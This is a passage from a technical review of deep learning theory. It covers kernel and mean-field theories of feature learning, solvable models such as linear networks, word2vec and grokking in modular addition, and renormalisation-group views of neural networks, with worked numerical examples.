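With P training examples and T time steps, each kernel is a table with PT rows and PT columns. Ten images and 100 steps give a million entries per kernel. All 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 100 steps would give 25 trillion, or about 100 terabytes at four bytes each. The computing time grows as P³T³, so doubling either P or T multiplies it by eight. Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate that solving the equations takes less computation than training a real network only if the network is much wider than PT, which is 1,000 for the ten images and 5 million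 for the full dataset.

Changing what the theory averages over can reduce the computation needed. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a version of dynamical mean-field theory in which the number of examples and the input dimension go to infinity. The equations then don't grow with the dataset, although each step still depends on all the earlier ones. Researchers have also evaluated an infinite-width theory on all of CIFAR-10 by replacing gradient descent with a modified, "projected" version of it. Neither method solves the equations for ordinary training on an arbitrary large dataset.

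### Kernels that adapt to the labels

The Bayesian approach, which conditions random networks on the training labels, leaves out training time and so avoids the factor T. Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel derived equations of this kind for fully connected and convolutional networks in *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning* (2021). In these equations, each layer has a kernel that depends on the labels as well as the inputs. The paper applies them to subsets of CIFAR-10.

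In *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks*, Fischer, Lindner and colleagues (2024) attribute this adaptation to the effect seen earlier in the ReLU network with a single input. Conditioning favours the finite-width networks whose kernels happen to fit the labels. The most probable kernel is a compromise between the labels, whose influence grows with the number of examples P, and the original ensemble, whose influence grows with the width n. The ratio P/n therefore determines how much the kernel adapts.

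In their equations, kernels pass forward from layer to layer, and a second set of quantities passes backward, carrying the mismatch between the output kernel and the "target kernel". Each entry of the target kernel is the product of two examples' labels, so it is positive for examples of the same class and negative for examples of opposite classes.

In a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and no activation function, the first-order version of these equations moves every kernel entry 1/n of the way towards its target. If two examples have a similarity of 0.5 and labels of +1 and −1, their target entry is −1, so with 100 neurons their similarity falls from 0.5 to 0.485. Each entry changes very little, but the changes are all aligned with the labels. With P examples labelled +1 or −1, together they add a component with an eigenvalue of P/n to the kernel, which is substantial if there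 are as many examples as neurons.

Fischer and colleagues compared the theory with networks sampled by noisy gradient descent on a version of XOR, which random features handle poorly, and on telling handwritten 0s from 3s. The predicted kernels were more closely aligned with the labels than the infinite-width kernel, and the sampled networks matched this prediction. Adaptation was strongest when the weight variance was somewhat below its critical value. The theory was less accurate for narrow networks and larger datasets, because their solution is valid only when the number of training examples P is much smaller than the width n. The XOR experiments mostly used 12 examples and 500 neurons. The theory predicts only the kernels, and they left the statistics of the outputs to later work.

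*Beyond NNGP* (2026) proves that when the labels' influence grows with the network's width, the most probable kernel differs from the infinite-width one unless all the targets are zero.

### One equation for a deep linear network

Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, found a case in which a single number replaces all the kernels. They take networks without activation functions and condition them on fitting the training data exactly. They average over the weights one layer at a time, from the output backwards, and find that the layers already removed affect the rest only through a scale factor, s. They call this back-propagating kernel renormalisation. The factor for the whole network satisfies

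1 − s/σ² = α(1 − r/s^L),

where L is the number of hidden layers, σ² sets the variance of the weights, and α = P/n is the number of training examples per neuron. The number r measures how surprising the labels are to an untrained network. With K as the kernel of the raw inputs, r = yᵀK⁻¹y/P. It averages 1 if the labels are random draws with covariance K. For the two-example kernel regression from earlier, with targets +1 and −1, it is (1 × 2 + 1 × 2)/2 = 2.

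For one hidden layer with σ = 1, r = 3 and α = ½ (for example, 500 training examples and 1,000 neurons), the equation becomes 1 − s = ½(1 − 3/s), or 2s² − s − 3 = 0. Its positive solution is s = 1.5.

The average prediction over the ensemble is k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, as at infinite width. Only the variance of the predictions changes, and it is s^L times the variance without hidden layers. In this example s is 1 at infinite width, so a network with 1,000 neurons has 1.5 times the infinite-width variance. With 500 neurons, α = 1 and s = √3 ≈ 1.73. If the average prediction has a squared error of 0.2 and the infinite-width variance is 0.4, the expected error is 0.6 at infinite width, 0.8 with 1,000 neurons and 0.89 with 500. With less surprising labels, such as r = 0.5, and α = ½, s is 0.81, so the narrower network does better than the infinitely wide one.

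The equation is exact for any data when the width, the input dimension and the number of examples all go to infinity in fixed proportions, as long as there are fewer examples than input dimensions. Li and Sompolinsky also applied it to ReLU networks by substituting the ReLU kernel. They did not derive this extension, but it worked well for modest depths.

Fischer and colleagues criticize kernel rescaling as an account of feature learning because multiplying a kernel by a constant cannot change which inputs it treats as similar, and they found that the kernels inside their networks changed shape as well as scale. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the kernel measured inside a network from the effective kernel that predicts its outputs. The two coincide only at infinite width. At finite width, the measured kernel can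 change shape while rescaling the effective kernel is enough to predict the error, as Li and Sompolinsky's networks show.

Baglioni and colleagues extend the approach to networks with activation functions, using an approximation with at most one number per layer. They object to equations for full kernels, which require a table with P rows and P columns for each layer. Such a table is hard to solve for, and when P is about as large as n it is no simpler than the weights. In tests with up to about ten layers and a thousand examples, the theory generally agreed very well with sampled networks. It deviated from them when the network was deep and the dataset large, and beyond five layers the sampled networks could linger in more than one state.

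So few numbers suffice when a network has about as many training examples as neurons, but according to *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025), such networks learn features only to a limited extent and are equivalent to well-regularised kernels. That paper studies a two-layer network with about as many examples as weights, where stronger feature learning can occur, but its analysis covers only random inputs labelled by a second network of the same form.

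### Fluctuations around the rich limit

In the rich infinite-width limit, every random initialisation gives the same kernels, but real networks differ from one initialisation to the next. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) calculates this variation to leading order. The kernels and outputs of a network of width n typically differ from their limiting values by about 1/√n, so their variance is of order 1/n. This is an expansion in 1/n, like Roberts and Yaida's, but it starts from a network that learns features and does not require γ₀ to be small.

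The first test used 1,000 copies of a two-layer tanh network with 256 neurons, trained on one example. The predicted variances of the errors, the kernel and the output on a test input were quite accurate. Copies with stronger feature learning made more similar test predictions. With more examples, the variance grows as P/n, where P is the number of examples and n is the network's width. In a linear case, the first correction stopped being accurate when P was comparable to n.

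The rich limit also describes training at large learning rates, where an expansion around a frozen kernel fails. For a tiny linear network, the equations are those of the catapult with γ₀² in place of 1/n. At a large learning rate η, the kernel rises to 2/η, the edge of stability, and then oscillates around it. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that averages over networks with 500 neurons matched this behaviour, and that the variance between networks could shrink during training.

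Their more realistic test used a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with eight copies at each width. Averaging the copies' outputs removes much of the random variation, but the averaged narrow networks still learned more slowly and did worse than the averaged wide ones. Bordelon and Pehlevan fitted an exponential to each loss curve and plotted the fitted rate against 1/n. The points lay on a straight line for wide networks, as a first-order correction requires, but departed from it below a width of about 100. At equal training accuracy, the wider networks also varied less from copy to copy.

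This result supports the predicted dependence on width. It doesn't test the predicted size of the effect, because nobody could calculate that for this network. In general, the calculation needs a table with about P⁴T⁴ entries for P training examples and T training steps, which is a trillion entries for 10 examples and 100 steps. The paper solves the equations only for frozen kernels, two-layer networks and deep linear networks.

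### Attention and depth

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bayesian approach to a single attention head. The head has to copy the previous symbol in a sequence of random symbols, as the first of the two heads in the induction mechanism does. The symmetry of the task makes it possible to describe the attention pattern with two numbers, the strength of uniform attention over all positions and the strength of attention to the previous position.

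With softmax attention, the usual kind, there are two candidate attention patterns. At about 300 training examples, the one with more copying becomes more probable, so the predicted pattern changes abruptly. The loss of trained networks falls sharply at about the same point. Linear attention, a simplified kind, first starts to attend to all positions equally and then shifts gradually towards the previous position. Sampling and ordinary training with Adam both confirmed the transitions. Huang and Deng (2026) say in their review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, that whether the change from lazy to rich learning is sharp depends on the model, and these two kinds of attention are an example.

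Other work also takes the depth to infinity. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer by the distribution of its parameters, as Mei and colleagues did for two-layer networks, and gives conditions under which training converges. To do this, it fixes one of the attention layer's weight matrices and adds an extra bias. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (2026) studies the convergence of training dynamics in large residual networks.

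### Similarities without features

These theories can predict how the similarities between inputs change during training, layer by layer. At infinite width, the prediction holds for each copy of the network, not only for the average over copies. The theories also give a causal account, in which errors change the neurons and this in turn changes the kernel.

The feature kernel doesn't determine the features themselves. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the first input gives activations of (1, 0) while the second gives (0, 1). Each neuron detects one input. In another network the activations are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), so each neuron responds to both inputs. Both networks have the same feature kernel, since each input's activation vector has a squared length of 1 and the dot product of the two vectors is 0. Dynamical mean-field theory also predicts the distribution of neurons, which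 would distinguish these two cases in a large population. But it would give only the share of neurons that respond in each way, not their location in a given network, and someone would still have to work out what the responses mean.

The attention theory comes closest to identifying a specific computation, because one of its two numbers measures copying. Lavie and colleagues could define that number because they chose the task and knew the correct attention pattern in advance. In a language model, the relevant patterns are not known in advance, and finding them is most of the problem.

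The equations are also hard to learn from when only a computer can solve them. Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning that sacrifices detail for insight, but a procedure that simulates thousands of neurons until its tables agree loses detail without necessarily providing insight. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), however, concludes from earlier work that suitably reduced descriptions can stay simple and still capture how kernels change. The best support comes from cases like Li and Sompolinsky's equation, which directly shows that surprising labels favour wide networks and unsurprising ones favour narrow networks. But their networks have no activation functions, and their average prediction is the same as that of kernel regression on the raw inputs.

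## Solvable models that predict which features are learned

In a few simple settings, theorists can write down the features a network learns and the order in which it learns them. This section covers networks without activation functions, an algorithm that turns words into vectors, and small networks that learn to add numbers modulo a prime.

### Linear networks learn one pattern at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training dynamics of a network with one hidden layer and no activation function. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally large, so everything the network can learn is contained in a table of how strongly each input correlates with each output. The singular value decomposition splits this table into independent modes, each of which pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern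 across the outputs and has a strength s.

Suppose there are two inputs, "canary" and "salmon", and ten outputs, each a property with value +1 or −1. The animals agree on eight properties and differ on two. One mode, with strength 4, links what the animals have in common to the eight shared properties. The other, with strength 2, links the difference between the animals to the remaining two properties.

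Let a be the weight from a mode's input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the weight from there to its output pattern. The network has learned the mode when ab = s. Gradient descent on the loss ½(s − ab)² gives

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

The difference a² − b² never changes, so if both weights start small they stay almost equal. Setting a = b and writing u for their product,

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

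Growth is slow at first, because u is small, and slow again at the end, because s − u is small. In between it is fast, which gives an S-shaped (sigmoidal) curve:

u(t) = s / [1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)]

where u₀ is the starting size. The mode is half learned at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s. With u₀ = 0.001:

| Strength s | Half learned at | Share learned by t = 1.5 | Half learned at, without a hidden layer |
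|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 98% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 17% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 2% | 0.69 |

The last column shows kernel training. Without a hidden layer the equation is du/dt = s − u, so the error shrinks exponentially from the start, and all modes take the same time. In kernel training only the inputs determine the speed of learning. With a hidden layer the targets matter too, because the mode's kernel is a² + b² = 2u, which grows as the network learns. For the strongest mode in the table, the kernel rises from 0.002 to 8.

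The features here are the input patterns of the modes, which anyone can calculate from the data before training. If the hidden layer has too few neurons for all the modes, the network learns the strongest ones. The random starting weights determine which neurons carry each mode, because the solution works equally well after any rotation of the hidden layer.

As a test, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on 32 items with 1,000 properties each, generated from a branching tree like a family tree of species. The predicted curves were a reasonable approximation for linear networks that started from small random weights and for networks with tanh activation functions. They warn that the agreement for tanh probably depends on the task. Simon and colleagues call the preference for strong modes a "greedy" bias, and list smaller initial weights, greater depth and noisier training steps among the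 things that strengthen it.

### Word vectors from counts of neighbouring words

Word2vec, an algorithm from 2013, represents each word as a vector, called its embedding. Training raises the dot product of the embeddings of words that often occur near each other and lowers it for random pairs. Famously, the difference between the embeddings of "man" and "woman" ends up close to the difference between those of "king" and "queen", although the training procedure doesn't explicitly require this.

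Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, derived the embeddings from word counts. They replaced the loss by its first few terms around zero and chose convenient weights for common and rare word pairs. Up to a constant, the loss then becomes the squared difference between the table of dot products and a target table M, whose entry for words i and j is

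M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

Here Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur together, and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. M is 1 for words that occur together three times as often as chance, 0 for words that do so at the chance rate, and −2 for words that never occur together.

The features are the eigenvectors of M. Each grows along the same S-shaped curve as a mode of a linear network, in a time of about ln(λ/s₀)/λ, where λ is its eigenvalue and s₀ its starting size. For example, with the four words "ski", "snow", "beach" and "surf", M could be 1 for each word with itself, 0.8 for ski with snow and for beach with surf, and −0.6 for every other pair. The feature with the largest eigenvalue, λ = 3, is positive for the two winter words and negative for the two summer words. The next, with λ = 0.6, is the same for all four words. The features that separate ski from snow, or beach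 from surf, have λ = 0.2. If s₀ = 0.001, the model learns the difference between winter and summer words at about t = 2.7, what all four words share at 10.7, and the difference between ski and snow at 26.5.

To see how much the two approximations cost, Karkada and colleagues trained on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 numbers per word. The table shows how many analogies of the king–queen kind each method completed correctly:

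| Method | Analogies |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1% |
| Top eigenvectors of M, no training | 66.3% |
| Best earlier formula from word counts | 50.6% |

The calculation behind the third row takes about ten minutes on an ordinary graphics card. The words closest to the three strongest features were first names and surnames, words about government, and words about geography, which are common topics on Wikipedia. The hundredth feature had no obvious meaning in either the theory or word2vec.

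The theory also applies to analogies. The difference between a verb's past tense and its participle, such as "went" minus "going", lies mostly along a few strong features, many of them related to history or change over time. As training adds features, the model first captures more of this shared direction and later adds mostly noise.

One weakness is that the order of learning depends on how the loss weights different word pairs. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) found that a simplified next-word prediction model learned all the modes at once under a reweighted squared loss, though language models normally train with cross-entropy. The clean steps in the word-embedding theory also come from its choice of weights. In word2vec itself the modes mix slightly, though the overall course of learning is similar.

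### Why the months form a circle

Interpretability researchers had found that language models represent the months as points on a circle and historical years as points along a curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to the same word counts. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The eigenvectors of a table of counts with this symmetry are waves, whatever the exact numbers.

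Four seasons illustrate this. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. Apart from a pattern that is the same for all four seasons, the strongest patterns are two waves that complete one cycle per year, both with eigenvalue 0.8. Using these waves as coordinates puts the seasons at the corners of a square, in calendar order, 0.63 from the centre. A weaker pattern, with eigenvalue 0.2, alternates between +0.22 and −0.22 from one season to the next, so the corners are not quite in one plane. Twelve months form a ring instead of a square. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, and the weaker, faster waves give it the ripples that researchers had seen in language models.

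Karkada and colleagues used Wikipedia to estimate how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance, then calculated the predicted curves and compared them with the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. The months formed the predicted ring and the years the predicted curve. The theory doesn't cover some other patterns. Gemma reads years one digit at a time, so its representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar. In the word vectors, the curve has kinks at the years of the two world wars because Wikipedia contains so much text about them. The theory predicted the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute size.

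They then set how often each pair of months occurs together to the chance level, which removed all the information in those counts. Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still formed the ring, because much of the vocabulary carries information about the season. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months. Similarly, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that the king–queen analogies survive the removal of all word pairs involved in the relation.

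The main thing this theory leaves out is context. A word embedding gives "May" one vector for both the month and the verb, which distorts the vector so much that the researchers excluded "May" when they computed the ring's axes. Gemma can use the rest of the sentence, and if a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. Word-pair counts don't explain how the layers do this.

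### A transformer that adds on a clock

Addition modulo a prime p is clock arithmetic with p hours. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this for p = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but still failed on the rest. Around the 10,000th pass through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

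They then reverse-engineered the trained network. It represents each number as an angle, and it does so at five different frequencies. At frequency 14, the number a becomes 14a/113 of a full turn. Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles, which the network does with the trigonometric identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c by summing cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the frequencies k. Every term is 1 if c is correct.

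One frequency would not be enough to separate the correct answer clearly from every wrong one. At frequency 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998. With the network's five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) equally weighted, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is too high by 8 scores 1.40.

The evidence for this account is strong. The five cosines explain 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Of its 512 neurons, 433 are well described by a single frequency. Removing the five frequencies from the scores reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%.

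Once they knew the circuit, Nanda and colleagues could follow its growth in copies of the network saved during training. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised, and the five frequencies played no part. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 the circuit formed, and the network came to rely on it even for the training pairs, but test loss stayed high. Then weight decay removed the memorised part and test loss dropped, so the jump in accuracy came at the end of a long, gradual change.

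### Formulas for the same features

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task. His network has one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. A neuron with frequency k receives the numbers n and m through wave-shaped weights, and outputs

[cos(wn + φ₁) + cos(wm + φ₂)]²,

where w = 2πk/p and the φ's are fixed shifts. Multiplied out, this contains the term cos(w(n + m) + φ₁ + φ₂), so squaring does the addition of angles. The weight to candidate answer q is cos(wq + φ₃). If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, the product contains cos(w(n + m − q)), with no shift left over. Summed over many neurons and all frequencies, these terms add up only if q is the correct answer. All the other terms keep a random shift and largely cancel, and they cancel better in wider networks.

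Gromov then trained such networks for p = 97. Gradient descent produced waves with φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ close to zero for most neurons, and their shifts cancelled the unwanted terms better than random shifts do. The formula extends to any sum of a function of n and a function of m, such as n² + m². Gromov had no formula for multiplication, although the network can learn it, and he could not predict which other functions a network could learn. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) found similar waves in a network that adds four numbers.

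A formula that solves the task does not explain why training would find it. Morwani and colleagues offered a reason in 2023, in a theorem that *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates. The theorem concerns the margin, the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one, for weights of a fixed overall size. If a network of Gromov's type has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the largest possible margin over all pairs of numbers, then each neuron has a single frequency, its shifts satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. This is relevant to training because some networks trained for a long time with a logistic loss, such as cross-entropy, approach a solution with the largest margin.

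For p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and Nanda's transformer used five. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the transformer has attention and ReLU neurons and was trained on only 30% of the pairs, with weight decay. The theorem correctly predicts that neurons specialise in one frequency, but we can't use it to predict how many frequencies a transformer will keep.

### What the random seed decides

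None of these formulas could have predicted that the network Nanda and colleagues trained would use frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If every number is multiplied by 2, modulo 113, all the sums remain correct, but a wave of frequency 28 becomes one of frequency 56. Because 113 is prime, multiplying by a suitable number can turn any frequency into any other. All 56 frequencies are therefore equivalent for the task, and which ones the network uses must depend on the random starting weights and the random selection of training pairs. Before training, each frequency is equally likely to end up in the circuit, and any set of five is as likely as the 55 other sets that multiplication turns it into. As with the attention heads in copies of Pythia-14M, a theory of the ensemble can be correct without predicting which parts a given network uses.

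In the linear network, the seed could matter through the starting size u₀, which alone determines the order in which modes of equal strength are learned. At strength 1, a mode that starts at 0.002 is half learned at time 3.11, and one that starts at 0.001 is half learned at time 3.45. It might be possible to identify the frequencies with a head start from the starting weights of a modular-addition network, but predicting which are learned would also require knowing how frequencies compete, which the linear theory leaves out.

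The timing of the jump is no easier to predict. Nanda and colleagues' measures of progress rise smoothly before it, but calculating them requires the five frequencies, which are known only after training. Barez and colleagues note that such measures typically have this limitation. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a jump will happen.

### Grokking as a move from lazy to rich training

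*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) explains the delay in grokking as a change between two training regimes. The network first fits the training data in the lazy regime, as kernel regression with its initial features. If those features suit the task badly, the training loss falls but the test loss does not. Later the features change, and the test loss falls too.

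Their main example has inputs with D dimensions and a target that is the square of the input's component along one direction. A kernel needs on the order of D² examples to learn this target, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. For D = 100, that is roughly 10,000 examples against 100. When the number of examples is between these, a network can generalise only after it has changed its features, so it may fit the training data before it generalises. This delay disappears with far more data, because lazy training also generalises, and with far less data neither kind of training does.

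Grokking should then depend on the output multiplier α, which makes training lazier when it is large, and on how well the initial kernel matches the target. Kumar and colleagues varied both in their example and found that the delay grew with α and shrank with a better match. By changing α alone, they could also remove or exaggerate grokking on MNIST digits and in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used. *Position* (2025) lists other ways to remove the delay, such as smaller initial weights or larger targets, and concludes that grokking is a special case of a badly initialised network.

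The best-known alternative explanation attributes grokking to weight decay. In this account, a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and weight decay slowly favours the generalising one because it gets the same result with smaller weights. According to Barez and colleagues, this theory predicted two new effects that experiments then confirmed: "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising, and "semi-grokking", in which the delayed generalisation is only partial.

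Weight decay cannot fully explain grokking, since Gromov's networks grokked with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Kumar and colleagues found the same for p = 23, and the total size of the weights increased during training. But Nanda and colleagues' transformers did not grok without some form of regularisation. Weight decay may be one of several things that can push a network out of the lazy regime. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) divides training into a quick stage that ends near the lazy solution and a slow stage that drifts towards the rich solution, and suggests that weight decay can trigger or speed up the transition.

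There are also reasons to doubt the lazy-to-rich account. Nanda and colleagues measured the circuit forming for about 8,000 passes before test loss fell, so most of the delay in that network was the time the new features needed to replace the memorised answers, not a wait for feature learning to begin. Gromov's networks also grokked, even though they divide the output by the width, which is the scaling that keeps wide networks in the rich regime. Evidently, we can't tell from the scaling rule alone how lazy a given network is at the start of training.

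*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) instead treats the jump, in Gromov's setting, as an abrupt switch between two states, like water freezing. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size as unresolved. Kumar and colleagues say that they cannot calculate how much data or time a network needs to grok, and that grokking with adaptive optimisers such as Adam is still poorly understood.

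The lazy-to-rich account predicts that features will change, but predicting what they will change into requires the formulas for modular addition.

### How far the results reach in language models

All three cases depend on simplifications that don't hold for language models. Saxe's network has no activation functions, so it can only learn relationships that are linear in the input. Its lasting results are the S-shaped learning curve and the finding that the network learns stronger patterns first. Other researchers have reported that language models also learn simple statistics, such as which pairs of words go together, before more complicated ones.

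The word-embedding theory ignores context and has one vector per word and no layers. It still comes closest to a real language model, because it predicted the shape of the months and years inside Gemma from text statistics alone. This prediction applies to an individual trained network and holds whichever random seed Google used, except for the orientation of the ring of months. The theory works for concepts with a simple layout, such as time and geography. Karkada and colleagues say that the shapes of hierarchies in language models, such as animal, mammal and dog, still lack an explanation of this kind.

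The modular-addition theories assume a tiny task with a known answer and a network with one hidden layer, and the theorem also assumes training on every possible example. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to understand even their small transformer, and their measures of progress apply only to modular addition.

Word statistics would produce a language model's circle of months whether or not the model used it for arithmetic. The last two cases therefore don't show that the model adds months by rotating around the circle, though the circle makes this possible. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues whose title states that Llama, Meta's language model, "uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts". If so, the shape of the model's representations doesn't reveal how it works out which month is five months after November.

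There is no general method for finding new solvable models. Simon and colleagues classify the models in the work of Gromov and Morwani, and in a 2025 paper by Kunin and colleagues, as nonlinear in both their data and their weights. Each model describes part of how such networks learn, but no common framework connects them yet.

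## Renormalisation and the averaging out of fine detail

The solvable models in the previous section leave out almost all the detail of a real network, and their inventors chose what to omit case by case. Physicists have a systematic procedure for making this choice, called renormalisation. It removes the finest details of a system a few at a time, each time adjusting the description of what remains so that its predictions stay the same. Researchers have applied the idea to neural networks in several different ways.

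### Removing every second spin

The textbook example is a chain of magnetic atoms, each with a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to point the same way, and the coupling K measures how strongly. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to a product over neighbouring pairs, with a factor of e^K for each pair that match and e^(−K) for each pair that differ.

Suppose we only want to know about spins 1, 3, 5 and so on. Spin 2 can point either way, so we add up the two possibilities. If spins 1 and 3 agree, the total weight is e^(2K) + e^(−2K), which is 7.52 for K = 1. If they disagree, spin 2 agrees with one of them and disagrees with the other whichever way it points, and the total is 2. Agreement therefore has 3.76 times the weight of disagreement. A direct coupling K′ between spins 1 and 3 would give a ratio of e^(2K′), so K′ = ½ ln 3.76 = 0.66. The general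 rule is

tanh K′ = tanh²K.

The odd-numbered spins now form a chain of the same kind with a weaker coupling, so we can remove every second spin again. Over three rounds the coupling falls from 1 to 0.66, 0.35 and then 0.11, and the remaining spins are those that started eight places apart. Each round leaves the joint distribution of the remaining spins unchanged, so neighbours in the new chain have the same correlation, tanh 0.11 = 0.11, as spins eight places apart in the original chain, (tanh 1)⁸ = 0.11.

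The scale of a description is the spacing between the spins it keeps, which doubles in every round. The cutoff is the finest spacing it still covers. A quantity is relevant if it grows from round to round and irrelevant if it shrinks, like the coupling here. A weak magnetic field that pushes every spin upwards is relevant. If the coupling starts at K = 1, a field of 0.01 grows to 0.020, 0.037, 0.059 and 0.072 in successive rounds and settles at 0.074. By then the coupling is practically zero, so one can find the magnetisation of the whole chain by treating the remaining spins as independent in a field about seven times stronger than the real one.

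A fixed point is a description that further rounds leave unchanged, such as a coupling of zero. A chain that starts with K = 2 also approaches zero, but takes six rounds to fall to 0.10. Physicists use the term universality for systems with different details ending up with the same large-scale description. It is most striking at phase transitions, where quite different materials follow the same power laws.

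On a two-dimensional grid, a common method replaces each 2 × 2 block of spins with a single number. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019) describes a version in which this number is the average of the four spins. Physicists generally have to approximate the calculation for such a grid.

### Do the layers of a network renormalise?

In a popular picture of image recognition, early layers detect edges, later ones shapes, and the last ones whole objects, much as renormalisation describes a magnet in larger and larger blocks. *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) turned this picture into an exact statement about restricted Boltzmann machines. Such a machine has a layer of visible units for the data, such as the black and white pixels of an image, and a layer of hidden units, with weights only between the two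 layers. Training uses no labels and adjusts the weights until the machine gives each image roughly its probability in the data. To build a deep network, researchers train one machine, use its hidden units as the data for a second one, and so on.

Mehta and Schwab compared this with an approximate form of renormalisation due to the physicist Leo Kadanoff. His method introduces a set of new, coarser spins and a function T that couples them to the old ones. Summing over the old spins leaves a description of the new ones. T has adjustable parameters, and the physicist picks the values that change the free energy, a single number calculated from the energies of all possible arrangements, as little as possible. The two procedures match if

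T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h),

where v is the visible units, h the hidden ones, E the machine's energy function and H the energy function behind the data. (Arrangements with low energy are more probable.) With this translation, the machine's hidden units have exactly the same distribution as Kadanoff's coarse spins. For the spin chain, Mehta and Schwab describe a stack in which each layer has half as many units as the one below, with the couplings 1, 0.66, 0.35 and so on as weights. Summing over the lowest layer is then the same operation as removing every second spin.

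The translation is of limited value as an explanation because it defines T in terms of E, and so holds for any restricted Boltzmann machine, including one with random weights. If training makes the machine reproduce the data perfectly, the corresponding step leaves the free energy exactly unchanged. But coarse spins that ignored the original ones would also leave it unchanged, so this condition doesn't guarantee that the hidden units record anything about the large-scale structure. Mehta and Schwab point out that the two procedures make different approximations when the fit is imperfect, and that hidden layers are often larger than visible ones, in which case the machine does not compress its data.

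Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, objected that we can judge a renormalisation scheme only after specifying which large-scale quantities it should preserve, such as temperature and pressure in physics. This makes renormalisation a kind of supervised learning, whereas Mehta and Schwab's machines learn without labels. Lin and colleagues considered it a matter of semantics whether to call a procedure renormalisation, and thought it more important whether ideas such as fixed points lead to concrete insights into learning algorithms. Mehta and Schwab replied in a short comment the same year that the objection misunderstood Kadanoff's method.

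The objection can still apply even if the algebra of the mapping is right, because the algebra doesn't determine which features the hidden units keep. Mehta and Schwab acknowledge that a task such as classification determines what is relevant. Their result also covers only restricted Boltzmann machines, whereas today's language models and image classifiers learn by gradient descent on their prediction errors.

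### The recursion from layer to layer

Roberts and Yaida's calculation of how randomness builds up with depth is renormalisation in a more literal sense. It averages over the random weights of one layer at a time to find the distribution of the next layer's signals, so depth plays the role of scale. Each layer multiplies a small change in the variance by a factor χ. The change is relevant if χ is above 1, irrelevant if χ is below 1, and neither if the network is tuned to criticality (χ = 1).

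The forum post *Renormalization Redux* compares this flow to curve detectors combining into cat detectors. The comparison is loose, because the recursion averages over each layer's random weights, whereas a cat detector depends on particular trained weights. The calculation also does not remove fine detail from the image. The post acknowledges that real AI systems are not in the nearly Gaussian regime that the calculation describes. Gaussian models can only use correlations in the data, and the post calls it an accident that MNIST digits are simple enough to be learned this way.

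The paper also mentions a theory by Halverson and colleagues in which the scale belongs to the input, such as the range of brightness in an image. Width, depth and the scale of the data are then three candidates for the direction in which to renormalise, and the paper leaves open how they relate in a real network.

### Unlearned modes as noise

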